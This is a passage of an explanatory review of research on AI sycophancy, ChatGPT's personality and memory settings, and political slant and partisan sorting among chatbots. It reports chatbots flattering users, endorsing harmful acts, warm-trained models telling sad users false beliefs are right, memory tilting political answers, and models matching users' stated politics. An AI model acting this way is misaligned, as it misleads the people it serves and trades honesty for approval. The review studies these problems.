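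A sycophantic assistant can hinder people even when a task has a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. When participants instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share with the unmodified chatbot. A person stuck on a wrong guess needs an example that contradicts it, and an assistant that works from that guess is unlikely to supply one. In the economic tasks, by contrast, the baseline chatbot raised some arguments on the other side.

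Incentives explain little of the difference between the two teams' results. Cheng's participants only stated an intention to return, while Conlon and Schwardmann's made a choice that could take effect. But those who made the choice also gave the more sycophantic chatbot lower ratings on ordinary questions about usefulness and enjoyment. The incentive was very weak as well, because the choice had only a 1% chance of changing one short conversation.

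The chance to compare advisers may matter more. Each of Cheng's participants talked to and judged only one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations in about an hour, some with each version, and could notice that certain chats supported whatever they had said. If comparison makes flattery less attractive, people who use several assistants should be less drawn to it than people who use only one. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of advisers each participant talks to.

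### Do companies already supply the level users like best?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' *bliss point*, the level of validation they like best. Either more or less flattery would then make the models less appealing. If so, competition should keep sycophancy roughly at its current level.

The experiments are consistent with this idea, but they leave a wide range of possible levels. Suppose that flattery runs along a scale and that a user's approval of an assistant at level *s* falls with the square of its distance from her preferred level *s\**:

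approval = −(s − s\*)².

She then chooses whichever of two assistants is closer to her preferred level, *s\**, so each choice shows only which side of their midpoint *s\** is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the condemning AI is at 0, an ordinary assistant at 6 and a more flattering one at 8. Cheng's result then implies that *s\** is above 3, and Conlon and Schwardmann's implies that it is below 7. That range includes the ordinary assistant's level, but also the level of a much franker one, such as 4.

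Naveed and Fain's objective version narrows the range of flattery levels that users might like best. If that version's flattery level is 4, users' preference for the ordinary assistant puts their preferred level above 5. Companies' assistants could still be somewhat more or less flattering than users like best. To find out, researchers would have to test assistants only slightly franker than the usual ones. They would also have to choose participants and topics carefully, since users may prefer more flattery when they ask about a quarrel than when they ask about a budget.

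An average can also hide opposite tastes. If half of users were 10 points more likely to keep the more flattering chatbot and the other half were 13 points less likely, the average effect would be the same loss of 1.5 points. No single level of flattery would suit both groups, and a company could gain by offering them different assistants.

If companies had all found the same preferred level of flattery, their models should behave similarly. They roughly do on requests for advice, where the 11 models in Cheng's tests endorsed the user in 77–94% of the replies that took a position. They differed widely on statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts, with Gemini endorsing the act 25% of the time, Claude 29%, GPT-4o 67% and DeepSeek 71%. Safety rules may explain part of that spread. But these products competed at the same time, so either their users wanted different things or this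 behaviour had little influence on which product people chose.

To see whether models have become more sycophantic over time, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot.

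Flattery could have held steady because companies had settled on the level users like, or because they had held back since the ridicule of April 2025 even though they would gain from more. The flattering update did well in OpenAI's own test that spring, which suggests that the commercial limit on flattery may be higher than these short experiments imply. The survey of models is also narrow, because it covers only first replies to messages about economic decisions. Flattery can stay level on this test and still change a lot on another, such as the one on which OpenAI measured a large fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

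Even if companies supply the level of flattery that users like best, that level may not serve users well. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. That considered preference conflicts with the low ratings for the objective version, although participants in that experiment didn't know it was more reliable. The ratings also leave out the other person in a quarrel. A market could settle at users' preferred level while people went on failing to apologise to their friends. Conlon and Schwardmann may therefore be right that competition won't make flattery much worse, and Cheng and colleagues may also be right that it won't reduce it.

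### Beyond the first hour

All these preferences come from brief encounters. Cheng's participants said whether they would use the AI again, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose a chatbot for another conversation within the hour. Neither team observed people paying for an assistant, cancelling it or switching to a rival, and neither followed participants long enough to learn whether a friendship recovered or an investment paid off.

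Demand for flattery could fall over months of use. Praise means less once a user has seen the assistant praise everything, and the consequences of bad advice have time to appear. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides mild evidence that experience helps. After a chat with the baseline version, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did. They may have been better at getting information out of a chatbot, or differed from occasional users in some other way.

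Demand could also grow because an assistant that always takes the user's side makes other people seem difficult. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a flattering AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and reports an effect of this kind over time. A person who finds her friends more tiring has more reason to go back to the chatbot, even if she enjoys their conversations no more than before.

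AI companies are in the best position to find out which effect is stronger. One of them could give a random group of subscribers a slightly franker assistant for six months and count how many renewed. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 wasn't such a trial, because it left no comparable group of users with the old model. Outside researchers could run a similar trial, but they would probably have to pay people to keep using an assistant they hadn't chosen, so the results wouldn't show whether those people would have stayed without the money.

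## Personality menus, memory and defaults inside one product

A company can try to keep both the users who want blunt advice and those who want comfort by letting each person adjust the same assistant. OpenAI promised this after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and in November 2025 Simo announced the company's menu of seven personalities for ChatGPT in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*.

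ChatGPT's menu now has a default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A seventh, Nerdy, is no longer available. Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these four controls to December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a less warm answer should be just as long and complete, but more neutral in tone. Users can write custom instructions, which are standing directions in their own words, for anything the menu lacks.

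A preset doesn't apply to the emails or code that ChatGPT writes for the user, and a saved memory or a request during the conversation can override it. OpenAI says that presets also don't change what ChatGPT refuses to do. So users can't pick a permissive preset or choose ChatGPT's politics, but they have some choice in how it handles disagreement. OpenAI recommends the Candid preset for checking plans when "sugarcoating would get in the way", which suggests that the other presets may sugarcoat more.

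OpenAI's sample replies show how much the presets differ. In one example, a user complains that someone read her message an hour ago without answering, and asks whether she is overthinking it. The Candid, Friendly and Professional presets all reply that she probably is. Efficient points out that she is assuming intent from silence. The default tells her it is "totally normal to start spiraling" and only hints at an answer, by saying that people's theories about silence are usually unhelpful. The replies agree on the facts, but a user who wanted permission to keep worrying would find it most easily in the default.

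### What users can change and what they can't

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and gives every rule a level of authority. The table follows the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) and includes some examples from the company's other accounts of the document.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
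| System | OpenAI only | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | Firms that build on the model | Information without regulated advice |
| User | Users and those firms, by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | The same people, even by implication | Tone, including whether to swear |

A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing, so the guideline against it gives way.

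OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the reasons for this scheme. If the company trained its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would have to judge a very broad range of moral questions. It therefore limits the fixed rules mostly to catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. To avoid being paternalistic, it makes as many of the other rules as it can guidelines. OpenAI relies partly on competition to discourage firms that build on its models from restricting users too much, because it expects such firms to lose business. But the same competition could reward a firm whose product is too agreeable.

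Users can adjust the rules on honesty. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the ban on lying was a user-level rule, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided answer, much as she can ask ChatGPT to insult her for fun. OpenAI wants truthfulness and objectivity to change only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see she has changed them. The Model Spec also says that personalization in ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level.

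If ChatGPT follows the document, choosing a friendlier tone shouldn't make its answers less accurate, and its memory of a user's past conversations shouldn't make its political answers less balanced. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet follow the document fully, so both expectations are open to testing.

Some limits apply whatever the user asks for. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. ChatGPT should therefore not tell a lonely user that it is all the company she needs, whatever settings she chooses and even if she would pay to hear it. OpenAI also says it does not intend to optimize answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

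### Whether a warmer tone changes the answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can change a model's tone without changing what it tells people. They took about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models of various sizes on the rewritten replies.

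The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the subject. The warm models gave about 7 more wrong answers per 100 questions, a relative increase of around 60% on average. Error rates rose most on medical questions and least on trivia.

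The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example from the paper, a user who is feeling down writes that she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm model expresses sympathy and tells her she is right. The team's summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), adds a more dangerous example. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model may treat the technique as an interesting idea.

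Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models made between 3 more and 13 fewer errors per 100 questions than the originals. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test. A company that relied on such tests would see little wrong with the warm models, just as OpenAI saw little wrong before the April 2025 update.

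It is unclear why a change of style made the models less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human writing learns that habit too. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections when it rewrote the replies, which the team could have missed because it compared only 50 of them with the originals. A company that used similar data to make a model friendlier could run into either problem.

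ChatGPT's warmth control probably has a weaker effect than this training. It seems to give a shared model a style instruction, though OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm instead of training them, accuracy still tended to fall, but by less and not in every case. The largest drop was 14 points, when the user had stated a false belief. All five models in the study date from 2024, and a developer can train for accuracy and warmth together. OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 friendlier.

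Turning warmth up doesn't necessarily give a user worse answers, but if it does, she will notice the kindness and miss the errors. The people who choose more warmth may also be the ones who write when they are sad, which is when the warm models made the most extra mistakes. To rule out worse answers, a company would have to test each setting on emotional conversations in which the user is wrong about something.

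### Why the default matters more than the menu

Neither of OpenAI's help pages on these settings gives the share of users who have changed one. Related figures vary a lot. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had opted out of its default feed, but by January 2026 at most about 2% of ChatGPT's subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day.

Suppose that a share *m* of users choose their own level of flattery, which averages *c*, and that the rest stay with the default, *d*. The average level across all users is then

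(1 − m)d + mc.

If 5% of users choose their own level and the rest keep the default, raising the default by one point raises the average by 0.95 points, while raising every user-chosen level by one point raises it by only 0.05. Even if 24% choose for themselves, as on X, a change in the default moves the average about three times as much as an equal change in the levels users choose.

The people who leave the default also differ from those who stay. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied wrote custom instructions against flattery because they had noticed it. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has no reason to look for Candid in the settings. A menu can therefore satisfy a company's most attentive critics while doing little for the people flattery misleads.

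OpenAI often changes the default style of ChatGPT's everyday model, and lists five updates to it between January and May 2026. A new system prompt in January made the model more conversational, and an update in February made it more measured. In March, one update cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback, and another cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to ask for more. Such phrases would tend to lengthen conversations, though the release notes don't explain how ChatGPT came to use them. The May update made answers easier to read and less likely to use bullet points.

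Most of these changes sound like improvements, though a caveat that one reader finds unnecessary can be the most important part of the answer for another. Users who disliked a change could still adjust the tone, but those who never opened the settings got the defaults OpenAI chose.

Users who choose a setting depend on the company not to change what it does. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long one of its reasoning models spent on a question at the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly reduced the time for the Extended setting, which is meant for people who want more thorough work. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

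### Memory as a choice made for the user

ChatGPT uses what it has learned from past conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. She can turn this memory feature off, but if she leaves it on, ChatGPT keeps adjusting to her without any further decision from her.

CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured how this affects political information. CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension put questions to ChatGPT through each participant's own account. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants had described their politics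 to the researchers, but the study did not have them do the same with ChatGPT.

The extension ran every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored each answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges were not told which answers had drawn on memory.

The researchers had to repeat questions because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question is the same. In an invented example, two answers without memory differ by 0.8 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.9. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference. The researchers found an effect of about that size, 0.12 standard deviations or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the participant's own party,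 by 0.10 standard deviations.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the sources and tone hardly differed. Newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model slant stories in a similar way, by choosing among true facts. Users can't easily detect this kind of slant, because each fact may be accurate and they never see the answers other people got.

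The results are preliminary and the effect is small. This small effect could be a slight tilt in most answers or a large one in a few. The memory setting also captures only part of personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and general location even with memory off.

Memory could produce this tilt even if ChatGPT isn't trying to please the user. If it remembers that a user worries about grocery prices, it may give more space to prices when she asks about tariffs. She might find that relevant and welcome it. But OpenAI wants objectivity to change only when the user asks for that, and these participants gave no such instruction for the test. Unless their saved instructions contained one, the tilt is a small example of the drift OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent.

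Memory also raises the switching cost, even when a rival that knew nothing about her would give her more balanced answers.

### Answers that change with the user's stated politics

The effects are far larger when users announce their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To some questions, they added one sentence in which the user, speaking "as a conservative Republican" or "as a progressive Democrat", asked for the model's view. They checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans.

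On the 500 most partisan questions, they found:

| Who was asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats', across the six models |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default and right for a conservative. They shifted eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive on the paper's main measure of distance between models and voters.

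Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that this imbalance comes from the models already assuming a left-leaning audience, rather than from a special tendency to please conservatives. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time if the questioner had no political label and 87% if the questioner was a declared progressive. In a separate test, most described the unknown questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also had less room to move further left. Either way, a model's score on a standard political test is a poor guide to what it will tell a conservative user.

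Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between these shifts and the small effect in the Princeton audit. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's politics outright, asked for the model's own view and made it pick from a list. The Princeton participants asked mostly about candidates and events, and ChatGPT could only infer their politics from its memory.

Real users often reveal their politics in passing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) imitated this in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked for the system's position on an issue and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted any answer that took no position as a refusal, even if it laid out both sides.

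On abortion, the systems followed quite different policies:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position for every kind of user and matched it to the user's politics.
- Google's Gemma refused everyone.
- Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt the conservatives' view.
- xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

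Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism, whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. But every system matched the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the ones that refused to take sides on abortion could have agreed with the user but had been trained or instructed not to. Developers therefore have considerable control over where personalization stops. They publish some of their rules, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a given behaviour comes from training, a system prompt or a filter.

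GPT agreed with everybody on abortion, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about objectivity. The scripted users asked for a direct answer but didn't ask for one that suited their politics. By contrast, only 2 of 576 answers recommended how to vote, which suggests that the kind of question matters as well as how hard the user presses.

These policies create different commercial incentives. An assistant that agrees with each user gives neither liberals nor conservatives a political reason to leave. One that refuses everyone risks annoying people who want an answer, but it can't offend them by taking the other side. Grok's policy gives conservatives a reason to stay and liberals a reason to leave. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both groups on abortion, but Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals.

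## Politically congenial chatbots and the feedback from their users

Agreeing only with conservatives on abortion, as Grok does, will win an assistant customers only if people choose AI systems partly for the systems' politics. This *political sorting* requires systems that differ politically and users who care about the real or perceived difference. If companies then train each system on the reactions of the people who chose it, sorting could push the systems further apart.

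### Chatbots with a political reputation

Conservative social media companies offer the most openly partisan chatbots. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on two political quizzes given to seven chatbots in 2025. Arya, from the social network Gab, answered almost every question as a conservative would. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. But when the researchers repeated their 80 questions, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of them, and it sometimes garbled a phrase as simple as "Strongly agree".

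Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its answers to political quizzes were left of centre. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had retrained it. A user who chose it for its politics would get fairly liberal answers with links to conservative outlets.

Grok was the only mainstream assistant whose answers had clearly moved since earlier tests. In July 2025 it named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the version released the next day named low birth rates. Grok moved right on one of the Brookings quizzes but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

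By October 2026 Grok's stated preferences looked much more partisan, at least when a tester forced it to choose. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. Local opinion made some difference, as Grok picked the Republican in only 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

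Few voters will have seen such answers. Convovo used the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps declined to answer the same question, though Parikh later got largely similar recommendations from them with simple prompts. The article also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about the elections.

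A Swedish test with more ordinary requests found much smaller differences. Before the 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the resulting 148,000 texts favoured no single party. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, but it was not far to the right. In the research paper, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), five models come closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, while Grok is equally close to them and to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party.

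GPT can look like a loyal Democrat or a careful moderate, depending on what the tester asks for. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the model's answers also change when they state the user's politics. A customer who wants a congenial assistant would struggle to identify one from a few conversations, and may go by the company's reputation instead.

### Which system people pick

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Michael Heseltine and co-authors tested whether politics affects people's choice of AI system. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four systems and then chose one, with payment for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely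 to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one.

The payment evidently didn't make people set politics aside, but they may not have knowingly given up accuracy for comfort. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, even readers who want only the truth trust a congenial source more, so a bonus for accuracy would give them more reason to pick it. The gap may also have grown for reasons other than the payment, since participants had seen more of the systems' answers by the later task.

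Participants also tended to return to a system they had preferred before. They did so in 71% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four systems. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand names therefore add some loyalty, but people returned mostly for other reasons, which could include better answers as well as congenial ones.

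People divide much more sharply along political lines when they can see an assistant's politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The researchers showed 293 Americans examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, then let them choose between the two. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

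These figures overstate how much people want a partisan assistant, because participants could not pick a neutral one. Many of the moderates may have picked the bot whose news outlets they distrusted less. More than a third of conservatives also chose the left-leaning bot, so participants were far from fully sorted by politics even though they could see the sources.

The choice of bot had less effect on what people believed. He and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after consulting a bot. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by about one point, and whether the bot shared the user's politics made little difference, although trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose somewhat less if the bot also seemed politically distant. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about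 one point. The left-leaning bot judged 88–91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80–86%, so people who picked the right-leaning bot ran a slightly higher risk of being misled. The bots might have differed more if He and colleagues had not told both to consult professional fact-checkers.

Sorting also occurs outside the laboratory. On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether a post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

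When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. But both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Republicans did not avoid unfavorable ratings of their own side by turning to Grok.

*@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Knowing that Grok had written a fact-check split participants' reactions to it along party lines, but knowing that Perplexity had written one did not.

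A company can have a better reputation with one party while its chatbot's answers lean towards the other. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. The gap had widened to 12 points by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's models lean towards the Democrats in most tests. National politics and the conduct of its executives may affect OpenAI's standing with each party more than ChatGPT's answers on issues such as abortion do.

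### The appeal of answers that take no side

Other experiments suggest that most people would accept a neutral assistant, and that many would prefer one. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers. The participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

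Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Republicans in the experiment preferred neutral answers to the models' ordinary ones, which leaned left, because the neutral answers were closer to what they believed. They might have liked a conservative assistant better still.

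Hall offers broader evidence in *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. He concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their politics. But the participants themselves decided which answers were slanted. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants saw chatbots as unbiased when the chatbots validated their views. If Hall's participants did the same, some of the answers they called neutral were ones they agreed with.

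Grok's scores in this research also suggest that its answers were further left than its political reputation. In late summer 2025, according to Hall, people who didn't know which model wrote the answers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. That same summer, Republicans on X were using it for fact-checks.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided relying on readers to say which answers were neutral. They had GPT-5.4 write one answer from each side of 20 controversial issues, along with a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. They also collected the default answers of five models. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted their approval to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to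 1 (strongly approve). The results include:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked answers from their own side best, but they liked balanced ones nearly as much. Conservatives' approval was 0.27 higher for conservative answers than for liberal ones, and balanced answers produced more than three quarters of that gain. The same was true for liberals. People also rated balanced answers almost as fair as one-sided answers that agreed with them.

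This helps to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. A user who must choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot has a lot to gain from picking her own side's. If a balanced assistant is also available, her side's bot is only slightly more attractive than the balanced one, and that small advantage could easily disappear if the balanced assistant were better at spreadsheets or already had her files.

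On a few issues, balance reduced approval far more than it did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". A company that wanted to win partisans over might therefore take sides on a few issues and stay balanced on the rest, which would also be harder for outsiders to detect.

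Conservatives slightly preferred Claude's default answers to Grok's when the names were hidden, but in Heseltine's experiment Republicans were the group more drawn to Grok. The studies used different questions and probably different model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference holds up, some political sorting comes from what people believe about a product's owner, and a company could attract partisans without giving partisan answers.

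Stray and colleagues didn't let participants choose between assistants, so they can't say how many would leave a balanced one. There is little evidence either way. The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions research in which users preferred personalized chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed.

### Training copies of one model on opposite audiences

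If users sort themselves by politics, a company that trains on its own users' feedback will learn from a lopsided audience. Törnberg and colleagues tested how much this could change a model. They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models, one on feedback from a mostly Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a mostly Republican one.

The researchers simulated the audiences using Pew survey data on how Democrats and Republicans had answered each question. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then judged the candidates, and each preferred the option most popular with her party over the least popular one. For one copy of the model, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other copy the shares were reversed. The researchers then asked both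 copies 160 questions that neither had seen in training.

The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of these questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs with a given model would have this result about 3% of the time.

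The effect sometimes spread to subjects missing from the training. Törnberg and colleagues removed whole areas, such as foreign policy or economic policy, from the training data and tested the copies only on the removed area. Qwen's copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions, in the expected direction. Mistral's differences carried over reliably only to economics and welfare, and GPT-OSS's often didn't follow party lines. An audience that gives feedback only about immigration might therefore also shift some models' answers on taxes.

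The experiment makes the feedback much more partisan than real feedback would be. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour option A, and the rest favour option B. If an audience of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans voted as individuals, 54% would choose A. In the simulation, everyone votes for their party's favourite, so 90% choose A. With 10 Democrats and 90 Republicans, A would get 46% from individual voting but gets 10% in the simulation. The gap between the two audiences is therefore 8 points with individual voting and 80 points in the simulation.

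The strength of the training also matters a lot. With a lower learning rate and half as many passes over the data, Qwen's copies differed on only 3% of questions and Mistral's on 4%. Törnberg and colleagues describe the stronger training as a stress test of the mechanism and do not present it as an estimate of what commercial products do.

In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, increasing the number of simulated users giving feedback on each question from 10 to 50 raised the share of questions on which the copies disagreed from 21% to 33%. The additional users repeated the same message more often, but the questions were the same and the users' opinions were no more extreme.

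Mixing the audiences' feedback narrowed the gap. The researchers replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, both copies learned from the same mix of people, so the remaining 3.8% disagreement is a rough estimate of the effect of randomness in training. Each row comes from a single run with one small model, but the decline is steady and large.

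A company could also keep its whole audience by training one model to answer Democrats and Republicans differently, much as ChatGPT's memory tilts some answers towards the user's party. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by labelling each simulated user's party during training. When they changed the label on a question, Mistral's answer changed 19–24% of the time and Qwen's only 3–4%. Mistral had shown the smallest gap between separately trained copies, and Qwen the largest. If that pattern held more widely, a model that adapted well to each user would need to shift less towards one party. Its users would still get politically different answers, though the difference would be harder for them to see.

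### A feedback spiral with two models

In a simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, users choose the models that fit their politics, training moves each model towards the views of the users who chose it, and the cycle repeats. The researchers call the result a *centrifugal alignment spiral* because the models can drift away from the centre without any company intending it.

Everyone in the simulation has a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). A user at position x gets a payoff of −a|x − z| from a model at position z, where *a* measures how sensitive users are to political fit. Choices are partly random, but a higher payoff makes a model more likely to be chosen. After each round, a model's new position is

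z + 0.05(f − z) − 0.01z,

where f is the average position of its users' feedback. The 0.05 is the rate at which the model learns from its audience, and the 0.01 is a pull back towards neutral. The pull stands for whatever a company does to keep its model near the centre.

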